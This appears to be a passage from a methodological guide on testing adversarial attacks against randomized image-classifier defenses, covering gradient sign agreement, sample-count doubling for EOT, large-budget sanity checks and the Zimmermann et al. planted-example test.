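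For an ℓ∞ attack, the agreement between signs is more directly relevant. If each estimate has the right sign with probability *p*, two of them agree on a share *A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of pixels, so

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

Agreement on 52% of pixels means that each sign is right 60% of the time. If this probability, *p*, varies between pixels, 60% somewhat overstates its average. The evaluator should repeat both measurements partway through the attack and near its end, because the noise at the original image may not be typical.

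Two estimates can also agree because they share the same bias or because strongly skewed derivatives give both the same wrong sign, so high agreement is not evidence that the gradient is correct. Low agreement is more informative because it means *m* is small for this defense, although many small steps may still make up for a small *m*.

### Testing the size of the attack

The evaluator can now double *m* until accuracy stops falling. If each drop is half the one before, as in the *DRIFT* test at 8/255, the last drop roughly equals the total of all the drops still to come. A last drop of six points is therefore far too large to stop at. It's best to compare the attacks before and after each doubling image by image, and to stop only when two doublings in a row fail to lower accuracy, because with a few hundred images a single such result could be chance.

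The curve can be flat even when the gradient is wrong, as it was for DiffPure, or so noisy that doubling the number of samples barely helps. The cosine *C*ₘ helps to identify the second problem. If it is close to zero, the curve is probably flat because the averaged gradient is still mostly noise.

Doubling *m* at a fixed *k* also doubles the total number of gradients, so the evaluator should compare attacks with the same *k* × *m*. In the *DRIFT* sweep, the attack with *m* = 20 used 800 gradients per image and the one with *m* = 5 used 200. Running 160 steps with five draws each would also have used 800, and would have shown how much of the 19 points came from averaging rather than extra computation. Each attack needs its own step size. If both attacks do equally well, they may have found the best perturbation, or they may share a bad loss or a biased gradient.

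The evaluator then rescores the finished images on fresh draws to avoid selection error. If the attack reuses the same *m* draws at every step and succeeds on those but not on new ones, it has overfitted, and *m* is too small. If it uses new draws at every step, a gap between the two scores more likely comes from selection error. An attack that is equally weak on old and new draws shows no gap.

### Tests with a known answer

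With a large enough budget, a working attack must succeed. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray, so no defense can average more than 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, however it uses randomness. With ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with a picture from another class, so accuracy should fall close to zero, and an attack that leaves it higher is broken.

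Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, since an unusually flat curve can be a sign of a weak attack even before ε gets large. On ViT-B/16, an attack that ignored *DRIFT*'s filters left 58.62% accuracy at ε = 20/255, while EOT-20 reduced it to 18.47% at only 8/255. *DRIFT*'s developers rightly describe the weaker attack's results as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

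Passing this test is weak evidence, though, because a large perturbation budget usually contains so many adversarial examples that even a poor gradient leads to one. The flawed original attack on boosted ensembles also passed.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test that works at the normal budget. They slightly modify the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example:

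1. For one test image, they sample points well inside the allowed perturbation set and other points at its edge.
2. They keep the defended network's internal features but replace its final layer with a two-class classifier, trained to separate the two groups of points.
3. They run the evaluator's attack from the original image. The edge points are within the budget and belong to the other class, so a sound attack should be able to reach that class.

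The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke these defenses passed it. The test identifies weak attacks without requiring a stronger one for comparison.

The test can't certify an attack, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones. Replacing the final layer can also hide a problem with the original loss, such as one that pushes towards the wrong class among ten. For a randomized defense, the planted point has to fool the new classifier on most draws, so whoever builds the test should verify that with many fresh draws. The evaluator can then run the test with several values of *m*. The smallest value at which the attack finds nearly all the planted examples is a sensible minimum for the real evaluation.
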